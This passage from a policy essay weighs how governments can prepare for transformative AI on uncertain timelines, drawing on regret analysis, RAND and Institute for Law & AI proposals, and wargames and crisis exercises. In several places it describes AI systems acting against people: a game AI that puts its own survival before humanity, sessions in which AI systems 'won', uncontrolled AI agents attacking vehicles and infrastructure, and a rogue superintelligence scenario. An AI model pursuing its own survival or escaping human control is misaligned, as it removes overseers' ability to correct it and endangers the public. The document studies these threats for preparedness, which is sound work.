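A CERN for AI could start sooner by using computers that Europe already has or plans to install. But CFG is sceptical of starting small and insists that "scale is non-negotiable" because underfunded, scattered projects have repeatedly achieved little. For safety research, it also recommends spending through existing bodies such as the European Research Council, which can pay out money quickly. Funding existing bodies is the better choice if takeoff comes early, even if a CERN for AI would be more worthwhile if it comes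 late.

These ratings describe how useful each measure would be once finished. A government deciding what to start today needs a rating that counts only the part it could finish in time. By that standard, hiring, cyber defence and research grants remain fairly robust. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, recruited former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. Capital-markets reform and a CERN for AI are still worth supporting in case AI arrives later, but they are poor protection against a takeoff in 2029.

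### Which policies depend on the timeline?

Sarma and colleagues at RAND sort policies by how much they depend on when AI arrives. The policies they call robust are worthwhile whether transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include building technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. These are general abilities, so they should stay useful even if developers start building AI in a completely different way.

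The case for some policies depends on when AI arrives. For example, strict safety requirements in the near future assume that it will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it will arrive late. RAND recommends that officials state such assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

Different policies should depend on different evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests before release, and planned as if new capabilities will arrive early. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs and wages, but only if the government has prepared that help in advance. Unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up, so the preparation has to start early.

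Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about preparing for early arrival than people who regard it as a precaution with few drawbacks. Strict rules may favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and hinder defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to ignore because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They are why licensing has a loss of 40 in the slow case of the regret table.

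RAND also warns against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them. RAND therefore wants triggers to prompt a reassessment. This avoids foolish automatic decisions but takes time. In the regret example, strict licensing would be the better choice if the reassessment took more than four months.

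RAND's robust policies don't hold up in every future either. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposed preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They advise governments to begin immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly.

### Are "no-regret" measures too weak?

In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025) that he was worried about betting on policies that would help only if powerful AI arrived soon. Until then he had recommended "no regret" actions that would help whether it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040: independent testing of AI models, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. But he also thought powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case these actions would "almost certainly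 not" be enough.

He gave three examples of stronger measures that governments or companies might regret if AI arrived late. Extreme security at AI companies could make life miserable for their staff and slow research. Mandatory testing by outsiders before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash, as California's SB 1047 did in 2024. Dramatic public demonstrations of how criminals could misuse AI might persuade politicians to act, but they could give criminals ideas. If no such misuse followed, they could also leave politicians less willing to listen next time.

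Security and testing appear on both of Clark's lists. He considers voluntary testing and moderate security useful on any timeline, but mandatory testing and extreme security worthwhile only on short ones. The lists differ mostly in how strict the measures are, so there is room for a compromise. In the regret table, testing capacity has no regret only in the middle case, so "low regret" would describe such measures more accurately than "no regret".

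Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for measures that work on any timeline. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that governments will have to oversee it because of its military uses, and that building the capacity for oversight will take years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later.

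Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, more government testing of models, better security standards and faster hiring, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. The plan is "radical" because governments would spend almost unlimited money on it. They argue that a measure is worth paying for if it has even a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history. The only downside they worry about is harm to innovation.

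Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, a few months after the legislature's vote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one of the world's best models, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, it would have needed amending almost at once. This is good evidence against fixed thresholds but weaker evidence against strict rules in general, because the law could let a regulator update the threshold, as Winter and Bullock themselves recommend.

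Their fourth assumption is a strong reason to start now, but it also means the strategy fails if AI arrives before governments have built the capacity. They accept that preparation may not be enough if transformative AI is imminent, and that "a substantive regulatory response" could then be necessary.

Winter and Bullock also decided against expanding emergency powers, one of the few tools that would work quickly. Laws such as the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, could allow a government to act within days. They worry that a government could use these powers to punish its critics or entrench itself, and cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they believe the government appeared to abuse such powers. The choice is sensible, but it makes their plan slower if AI develops quickly, when speed matters most.

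Others think stronger measures can be robust too. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an indefinite pause on frontier AI until it is safe to continue makes sense on almost any timeline. She thinks a policy is probably too fragile to work on if every new forecast changes whether it is worthwhile.

Whether she is right depends largely on how much harm a pause would do if AI were going to develop slowly anyway. The comparison between licensing and testing in the regret table also depends on this kind of harm. If the loss from licensing in the slow case were 20 instead of 40, licensing's largest regret would fall from 35 to 15, the same as for testing capacity. Someone who expects strict rules to do little damage to innovation can therefore consider them robust without believing that AI will arrive soon. Winter and Bullock expect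 the damage to be large, because they think new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

A pause would also take time to put in place. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance that an international ban on frontier AI will become law in the near future, and the technology to verify one isn't ready. In a fast future, a pause that takes five years to negotiate would be no better than a CERN for AI that takes five years to build. Advocates of strong measures are right that mild ones may be too weak, but they still have to show that their own could take effect in time.

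Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, recommends considering both how likely a timeline is and how much a given effort would achieve on it. By that reasoning, governments should not concentrate on the fast case just because it is the most frightening. The same reasoning favors measures that governments can complete within a year or so, because they have value on both short and long timelines.

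The most promising compromise is to prepare the measures on Clark's second list without imposing them yet. Winter and Bullock support rules with built-in triggers, which they call "if-then commitments". A licensing law with such a trigger would cost companies little in a slow future. In a fast one, it would save the eight months that the hypothetical inspection law spends in parliament. In the regret example, a shorter delay of seven months made testing capacity lose to licensing. The government would still need enough trained inspectors when the law took effect, so it would have to start hiring them long before it knew whether it would need them.

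## What happens in games that play through years of AI development?

In the regret table, officials always carry out the policy they chose. Real officials may start late, lose interest, or find that a rival has moved first. A game includes these possibilities by having people make the decisions. If it covers a decade of AI development, its designers must decide how much time passes between moves and how far AI can advance in that time.

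### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State developed Intelligence Rising, the best-documented game of this kind. Players usually form four teams, representing the American government, the Chinese government, and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years, and a session of about four hours often spans ten to fourteen years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began.

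Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe the rules. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack, and decides which AI research to fund. It can keep these choices secret, and nobody knows what the others have chosen.
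3. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using judgement, dice and the teams' resources: a budget and scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.
4. New AI products appear, along with "concerns", which are harms that the teams can try to reduce.

The players' research spending largely determines what AI can do next, by moving them along a "technology tree", a chart that shows which advances depend on others. The tree has four levels and ends in AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

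The facilitator also decides how hard a policy is to carry out. For example, an American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress or a lawsuit.

### 43 games

Gruetzemacher and two other facilitators ran 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours in total, between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. The others were mostly for students, training courses, think tanks, charities and AI companies. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. No government department is among the listed groups, though three groups are listed only as "other". The players who represented governments therefore knew a good deal about AI but probably less about how a ministry works.

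The facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. For the study, each of them reread their own forms and separately listed the patterns they remembered. A colleague who had not run any games then helped them group the answers. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened in "most games", they are reporting an impression, not a count. The three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the study, as they acknowledge.

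### Racing, agreements and late governments

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Their players spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of the players knew the risks well. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

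The United States and China often began negotiating in the last turns, but usually failed to find a deal that suited both. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Cheating was harder when the players had put more effort into verification. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then signed a treaty with strict verification.

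Governments were mostly slow to respond. Some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching the last level of the tree. Some governments that had acted firmly on safety early on turned to other goals a few turns later. Governments also tended to be late in trying to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them.

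American elections made this worse. They take place every second turn, and the American team sometimes used all its actions in the turn before an election to help its party win. A team that did so every time would have only half its actions left for governing. Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

### How much of this comes from the rules?

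The game's designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulated them or planned ahead, so a passive government was bound to fall behind. They also set AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to surprise players and partly so the game would end while world politics still looked familiar. Real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to those estimates.

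The limit of two actions per turn is meant to represent limited attention, but because a turn lasts 24 months, it gives a government only one policy action a year on average. In reality, three American states passed laws on frontier AI within a year while the EU was amending its own. The game also lets governments pass some laws too quickly. A law can pass within a single turn, which would have been too short for the AI Act. California's SB 53 and the hypothetical inspection law would both fit into one turn, so the game doesn't capture the large difference between their lead times.

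Turn length is therefore an assumption about speed. A government's position depends on how many policy actions it gets for each advance in AI. In a ten-year game, it has ten actions to deal with four levels of technology, or 2.5 per level. If AI reached the last level in five years, the government would have 1.25 per level. Allowing only one action per turn would have the same effect without AI developing any faster.

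A facilitator could easily set up a strict schedule stress test by running the same game with one-year and two-year turns, keeping AI progress per year the same, and seeing whether governments still fell behind. But the core rules hardly changed over the 43 games, so the results can't show whether governments would have kept up if AI had been slower.

Turns also take little real time. If five to seven turns fit into four hours, players get at most two minutes for each month of the story. In one game, the American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most work on more capable AI. It then quietly let Alphabet, Google's parent company, develop cyber weapons in breach of the agreement, because China was gaining a dangerous lead in that field. Alphabet went further and began work on AGI. By the time an American player noticed, the team had used both its actions for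 the turn. The player had two minutes to find a way around the two-action limit and didn't find one. China attacked the company, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

The players had rushed the agreement. The Chinese player had left a ban on hacking out of the second draft, and the American player signed it without noticing. Real diplomats also make mistakes under pressure, but over six years they would have had lawyers read the text. Last-minute deals may therefore fail more often in the game than in reality.

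Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that government players lacked imagination. That may be true, but governments had to invent their policies, while companies could choose from a ready-made tree of technologies. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into the governance of frontier AI. They excluded the games that used it from the study, though comparing them with the other games might have shown whether governments had been short of ideas or of time.

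### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's game covers a shorter period in more detail. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another played his chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. If a round covered three months, players had ten minutes per month, at least five times as much as in Intelligence Rising.

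The pace of AI in this session came from *AI 2027*, not from the players' research spending. That suits a stress test, because everyone faces the same schedule. Adler played the AI, and dice determined that it would put its own survival before the good of humanity. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than he did. A policy that works against a human player could therefore still fail against a real superintelligence.

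*AI 2027* reports that about 25 exercises informed its scenario. Such exercises are a sensible way to find out how a president or a company might react, but they also mean that the scenario isn't independent of the games. If a game that runs at the pace of *AI 2027* ends much as the scenario does, the result adds little evidence that the scenario is right.

Two later sessions varied which government took the danger seriously. In one, the American government was more alarmed and more competent than the organisers expect in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was more alarmed and competent, while the American government behaved as expected. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't want to stop, and the AI systems won easily. The organisers' instructions determined which government wanted a pause,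 so the games aren't evidence of whether a real American president would want one. They suggest that China couldn't bring about a pause alone, but this is based on one session, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder.

China also had little time, because that session began about nine months before superintelligence. If the American team had introduced the inspection law in the first round, it would have been eleven months late. A game that starts this close to superintelligence can test executive orders, emergency deals and military threats, but hardly any legislation. Most of the policies in the previous sections would have to be in place before the game starts, so the result depends on whether the organisers assume they are.

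Running the game from different starting points would help, but *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI*, by members of the emergency-response group Sentinel, reports that Eli Lifland found it laborious to vary the starting situation or the speed of takeoff in his team's exercises. The team also had no experts to play the Chinese government and sometimes none for the American one. Players forgot important options or didn't know which actions were reasonable.

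Sentinel's program, grim, uses language models to do the facilitator's job. One model proposes possible outcomes for each action and estimates their likelihood, the program picks one at random, and another model turns it into a story. The group hopes to run 5 to 100 times as many games this way. That could be enough to test the same policy at several speeds of AI development and compare the results, although those results would depend on the language model's assumptions instead of a facilitator's.

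### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. This was a scenario workshop, not a game, so participants didn't take turns or make moves that changed what happened next.

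In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five possible speeds of AI progress with two levels of human control over AI and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They picked five for their scenarios, mostly extreme ones, because they thought governments were neglecting these.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
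| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Economic upheaval and a gradual loss of human influence | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War between their owners | Cooperate internationally to prevent conflict |
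| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

None of the five stops at AGI, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that stage to be very short. They consider AGI or superintelligence possible within five years, and perhaps within one or two. They think even a 5 per cent chance within five years would oblige governments to prepare. Their boldest recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. If the United States and China won't cooperate yet, they recommend that other governments prepare agreements that the two countries could join later.

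All five scenarios are set in 2030, so they have the same limitation as the British ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that they could have chosen 2027 or 2035 instead, and that this would only change how likely each level of capability is. That is correct for forecasting, but the year matters a great deal for policy. If negotiations began on the date of the workshop and took four years, a treaty would be ready in March 2029, in time for a superintelligence in 2030 but not for one in 2027.

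The deadlines in the workshop's advice are events rather than dates. It says governments should bring AI companies under democratic control before the companies create superintelligence, because afterwards the companies might control the government. Governments should also prepare to isolate or destroy a data centre that contains a rogue system and, if necessary, to shut down much of the internet. Such a shutdown would be survivable only if essential services already had backups that work offline.

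Most of the remaining advice relies on international cooperation, which is usually slow. By the estimate quoted earlier, the verification technology for an agreement between the United States and China would take one to two years, so on the shortest timeline it could come too late even if both governments started immediately. The workshop's report appeared in 2026, at least nine months after the meeting.

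## What do crisis exercises with officials reveal about institutions?

Most players in Intelligence Rising came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. RAND's "Day After" exercises bring in current and former officials and cover a much shorter period. Participants face a single near-future crisis and have about two hours to agree on advice to the head of government.

### How a "Day After" exercise works

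According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used crisis exercises to study nuclear proliferation before they applied them to attacks on computer networks in 1995. From January to June that year, they ran one exercise six times, refining it as they went. Its scenario was a conflict between Iran and the United States that threatened Saudi Arabia.

RAND now uses the format for AI crises and calls the programme Infinite Potential, which is also the title of every report on it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe the rules in their report on a scenario named Robot Insurgency. Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting, which goes like this:

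1. An expert briefs the participants on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and news, and answers their questions.
2. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.
3. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again.
4. The facilitator asks them to reconsider their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

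Notetakers record the issues on which the advice depended, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans (or "playbooks") they wished existed. They also record needs that the discussion only implied, so some items on the lists are RAND's interpretation rather than something a participant requested. Because the notes focus on what was missing, the exercises are better at finding gaps than at showing what already works.

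The exercise is easy to repeat because participants don't have to prepare. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total, which works out to 13 to 14 players per two-hour run. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its programme page, *"Day After" AGI Games*.

The format rests on Smith and colleagues' expectation that AI policy will develop through crises that demand a response. They think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through laws and policies made in advance, because its effects are so uncertain. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risk without waiting for a catastrophe, but those laws mostly require plans and reports, so a government would still have to improvise much of its response to a crisis.

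The crises are normally set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants must assume that technology, politics and the country's weak points have changed little by then, except where the scenario specifies otherwise, so they have to manage with roughly today's laws, staff and equipment. The hypothetical inspection law, with its twenty-month lead time, wouldn't be ready for any of these crises. Robot Insurgency allowed even less time, since it was first run in spring 2025 and its story began in late 2025 or early 2026.

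### The scenarios and the people who played them

The first *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China tries to reach AGI within a year. Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, is about AI agents that nobody controls. In later *Infinite Potential* reports, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe Viral Uplift, a scenario about AI and biological weapons, and Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) summarise the results of the largest set of games, which concerns the economy and society. Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

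RAND's European branch worked with the British AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run this type of exercise abroad. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which the participants played cabinet members.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | Main question for the players |
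|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support | Is the claim true, and would being first give a lasting advantage? |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible | Who did this? |
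| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Should the government restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them? |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | Advanced AI severely disrupts the economy and society | Can governments respond before their existing tools are overwhelmed? |
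| FlowGPT (Europe) | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks on a large scale, then a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards | When does this become a national crisis? |

Only 17 of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency's four runs were current or former members of the US government. Eleven of those 17 took part in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The officials had relevant experience in the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and in the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries.

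Viral Uplift's 119 participants were also a mix of senior officials, analysts and specialists, and the economic games included people from business and civil society. The European sessions come closest to testing serving governments, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each and 45 to 60 in total.

### How an open-weight model removed the government's leverage

FlowGPT is a fictional frontier model whose developer the government has funded and publicly praised. This support gives ministers some influence in the first turn. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block abusive customers or tighten safeguards overnight, and a government that funds the company can press it to do so.

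The influence comes with a conflict of interest. Acting against the developer would mean admitting that the government had backed a product without controlling it properly, and damaging a company that the country regards as a strategic asset. Shamir and colleagues list this conflict among the issues that dominated the discussions.

In the second turn, the competitor's model is open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run it on their own computers. No company can cut criminals off any longer. Safeguards are harder to apply, and nobody can easily monitor what people do with their copies. The ministers can still regulate FlowGPT, but criminals can use the competitor's model instead.

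The first round of restrictions may still gain time, even after the turn. Suppose the restrictions on FlowGPT work perfectly, the open-weight model appears six months later, and the country needs eighteen months to secure its hospitals and power companies. The restrictions protect them for six months and leave them exposed for the next twelve. If the open-weight model took two years to appear, the same restrictions would be enough. How long a control on one company's model remains effective therefore depends on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones.

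After that date, the government mostly has to protect the likely targets. Participants' proposals ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Of these two, only the simulated attacks would still help much once the competitor's model was in circulation.

### Recognising a crisis

In Europe, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Cybercrime happens every day, and they had no agreed threshold for when a rise in AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a matter for the police and technical agencies. Shamir and colleagues list setting escalation thresholds in advance among the participants' priorities.

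Such a threshold can trigger a cabinet meeting but leave the decisions to ministers, so it needn't be one of the automatic "trip wires" that Sarma and colleagues warned against. If ministers agree to meet whenever, say, attacks put five hospitals out of action in one day, they don't lose time arguing about whether to meet, and a false alarm takes up only an afternoon.

A threshold like this wouldn't have helped the players in Robot Insurgency. Their scenario involved 26 deaths and disruption across the country, so they had no doubt that it was a crisis. They needed to know who had caused it, because each answer led to a different policy towards China.

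| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

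A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating possibly compromised data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The participants called these "no-regret" options, although isolating a data centre also cuts off its innocent customers.

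In all four runs, participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Those who couldn't rule out further attacks leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Poor information could therefore lead a government to do too much as well as too little.

The scenario in Two Moonshots involved no visible damage. Participants' views on whether the American company had crossed an important line, and on how much time the government had, depended on what they meant by AGI. As in RAND's 2024 exercises, people with different definitions gave different advice about the same event. A government that wants to use "AGI" as a threshold would first have to settle on a definition, preferably before a company with a financial interest in the answer proposes one.

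Shenk and colleagues report that participants in Viral Uplift gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Of the four settings that define a timeline, warning time is probably the easiest for a government to improve by itself, because it can pay people to look for a dangerous capability even though it can't decide when one arrives.

### Getting independent information

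Participants in three of the scenarios needed technical information that didn't depend on the developer, which makes this need one of the best-supported findings. In the European sessions, the government had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on the developer's voluntary account. In Two Moonshots, participants had to judge whether an American company had really built AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted people who could take a rogue AI agent apart quickly, find out where it came from and develop countermeasures.

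FlowGPT's developer has reason to mislead the government by understating the danger, because it wants to keep its product on the market, while the company in Two Moonshots has reason to exaggerate its achievement, because it wants public support. Officials need somebody who can test the model, because assuming that developers play down their models won't correct for both.

Participants disagreed more about how the government should get AI expertise than about whether it needed it. In Robot Insurgency, many pointed out that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need a partnership with AI companies instead of its own laboratory. A partnership could be faster to arrange, but the government might then depend on a company whose model was under suspicion. An agreement with several companies would reduce this problem, since a competitor could examine the model.

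The European participants saw public money as a way to get information from developers. A government that funds a developer or buys its products can make access to information a condition of the contract. It has to do this before the crisis, and the approach works only for companies that want the money. The publisher of a foreign open-weight model may have no contract with the government, though anyone can examine the model's weights.

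Some of the missing information is unrelated to AI companies. In Robot Insurgency, evidence of the agents' activity was on private firms' networks, and the government could see it only if the firms cooperated. The participants also found it hard to judge an AI that didn't communicate and had no known motives. They wanted to understand its "psychology" before deciding how to deal with it, but it isn't clear that anyone could explain it to them at short notice.

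*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND study, also recommends expanding the pool of AI experts available to the government. Its agreement with the exercises is useful, although it comes from the same organisation. The study also offers decision-makers guiding questions about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### Legal authority

The exercises provide the least evidence on whether officials would be allowed to do what they recommend. Participants advise a president or sit as a cabinet, and fictional staff supply the options they discuss. No judge can stop them, and no parliament has to vote. A group can recommend shutting down every delivery robot in the country without identifying a law that permits it.

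Legal questions also came up in the exercises. Predd and colleagues found that participants who expected a lasting advantage for whoever reached AGI first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Those processes include the checks that keep an emergency measure lawful, so a plan that depends on skipping them might be challenged in court. Participants who doubted the advantage had less reason to take that risk.

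In two runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, participants discussed whether manufacturers should build shutdown switches into connected machines, and raised concerns about security and civil rights. The government could use a switch meant for rogue robots to stop a protester's car, and a hacker might find a way to use it too. Participants also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that is neither a state nor a person. Existing rules presumably didn't cover such an opponent, but the exercise couldn't establish which laws would need changing.

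RAND published the results of the European exercises on 1 July 2026, a month before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. If FlowGPT appeared today, the Commission could use its new powers and, in a serious case, have the model withdrawn from the market. These powers would make the first turn easier but would help much less in the second, because a withdrawal can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

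*Red Kraken* describes an exercise that another American think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two House of Representatives committees. A bipartisan group played the American government in a crisis that began in summer 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Members of Congress are well placed to notice where a response needs a new law. The AI agent could also react to their moves, whereas in RAND's exercises the next stage of the crisis is written in advance.

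### Coordination inside government and with companies

In Robot Insurgency, participants in every run wanted to shut down the machines that the attackers had compromised or might compromise next. They couldn't identify those machines because nobody had a list of the connected robots, vehicles and control systems in use, or knew which were most vulnerable. The groups instead used the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which names industries such as energy and water but not the specific facilities an official might need to disconnect, such as a particular pumping station.

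Shamir and colleagues found a similar gap in Europe. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. The American participants mostly worried about switching systems off safely and the Europeans about ranking them for protection, but both groups needed an existing survey of those systems.

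A response to an AI-enabled cyberattack also involves many parts of government. Hodgson and colleagues cover possible measures in diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence, as well as dealings with companies. The "Day After" format probably understates the work of coordinating these measures. It begins with all the senior people in the room and the options already drafted, whereas real departments would need time to draft the options, argue about them and gather everyone for the meeting.

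Even a well-coordinated government would need companies to carry out most of its decisions. Many of the machines in Robot Insurgency belong to private firms, and some come from foreign manufacturers. One group noticed that AI agents on this scale would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks the government would use to contact those firms. The group asked for a separate, secure means of communication. All four groups wanted backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care.

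Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, assume that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. They draw on interviews, published research and five tabletop exercises to ask what businesses and other organisations could do under existing law. Some of their suggestions would fill the gaps that officials found. For example, they recommend that even small companies keep an inventory of their uses of AI, name an executive responsible for them, and have a procedure for a person to override the system in important cases. An official who wanted to isolate a compromised AI system could then ask each company what it runs and whom to call.

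They also suggest that insurers, investors and large customers reward developers for managing risk well. These groups can change their terms without waiting for a law. But insurers, like ministers, have difficulty judging a model's risks if the only available account comes from its developer, so private pressure works better once someone else can test the model.

Participants in Viral Uplift disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on specific groups that might misuse them, and over how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Better coordination wouldn't remove this disagreement, because a health department, a science ministry and an intelligence agency could reasonably give different answers. Agreeing in advance on who decides would save time, but whoever decides would still have to make an unpopular choice.

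### Working with allies and rivals

All four Robot Insurgency groups concluded that they would need other countries' help, including China's, against AI agents spreading around the world, but they thought it would be difficult to set up communication in time. They wanted a confidential channel to China on this specific danger, opened before the crisis so that both sides would already know the problem and each other. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

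The European participants reached a similar conclusion about timing. They needed international cooperation to manage models that cross borders, but negotiations were too slow during the crisis, so they wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. They also debated how widely to share intelligence about the attacks. A small group of trusted allies could exchange details safely. Sharing with a larger group would help more potential victims, but the group might include adversaries.

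In Two Moonshots, participants disagreed about the purpose of talking to China. Those most worried about falling behind recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those more worried about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Besides the problem of speed, the American government would first have to decide what it wanted.

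The difference between the scenarios matters for anyone who hopes that a crisis will bring rivals together. In Robot Insurgency, cooperation became the obvious choice only after participants learned from the second briefing that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In the first turn, when the attacker could still have been China, participants discussed some options that would have made later cooperation very difficult.

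### Communicating with the public

The evidence on public communication is thinner and less consistent. Only two of the four Robot Insurgency groups chose to discuss it. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent panic. After learning about the AI agents, they considered what people might do to protect themselves, and disagreed about what the government should encourage. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, as in a civil defence campaign, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups wanted a communication plan, but neither decided what to tell people to do.

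The European participants found it more useful to give specific, practical information to those most at risk than to issue a broad warning or stay silent. This approach suits a wave of criminal attacks, in which a hospital's technical staff can act on the right instructions. It helps less when robots have killed people in a large city and everybody wants to know whether it is safe to go outside.

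In a long disruption, who delivers a message may matter more than its content. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that unions, professional bodies and community organisations could provide credible information about AI and practical support for people whose work changes. Officials can start building relationships with these groups now, which will probably be easier than first contacting them in the middle of a crisis.

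### Which failures are due to speed?

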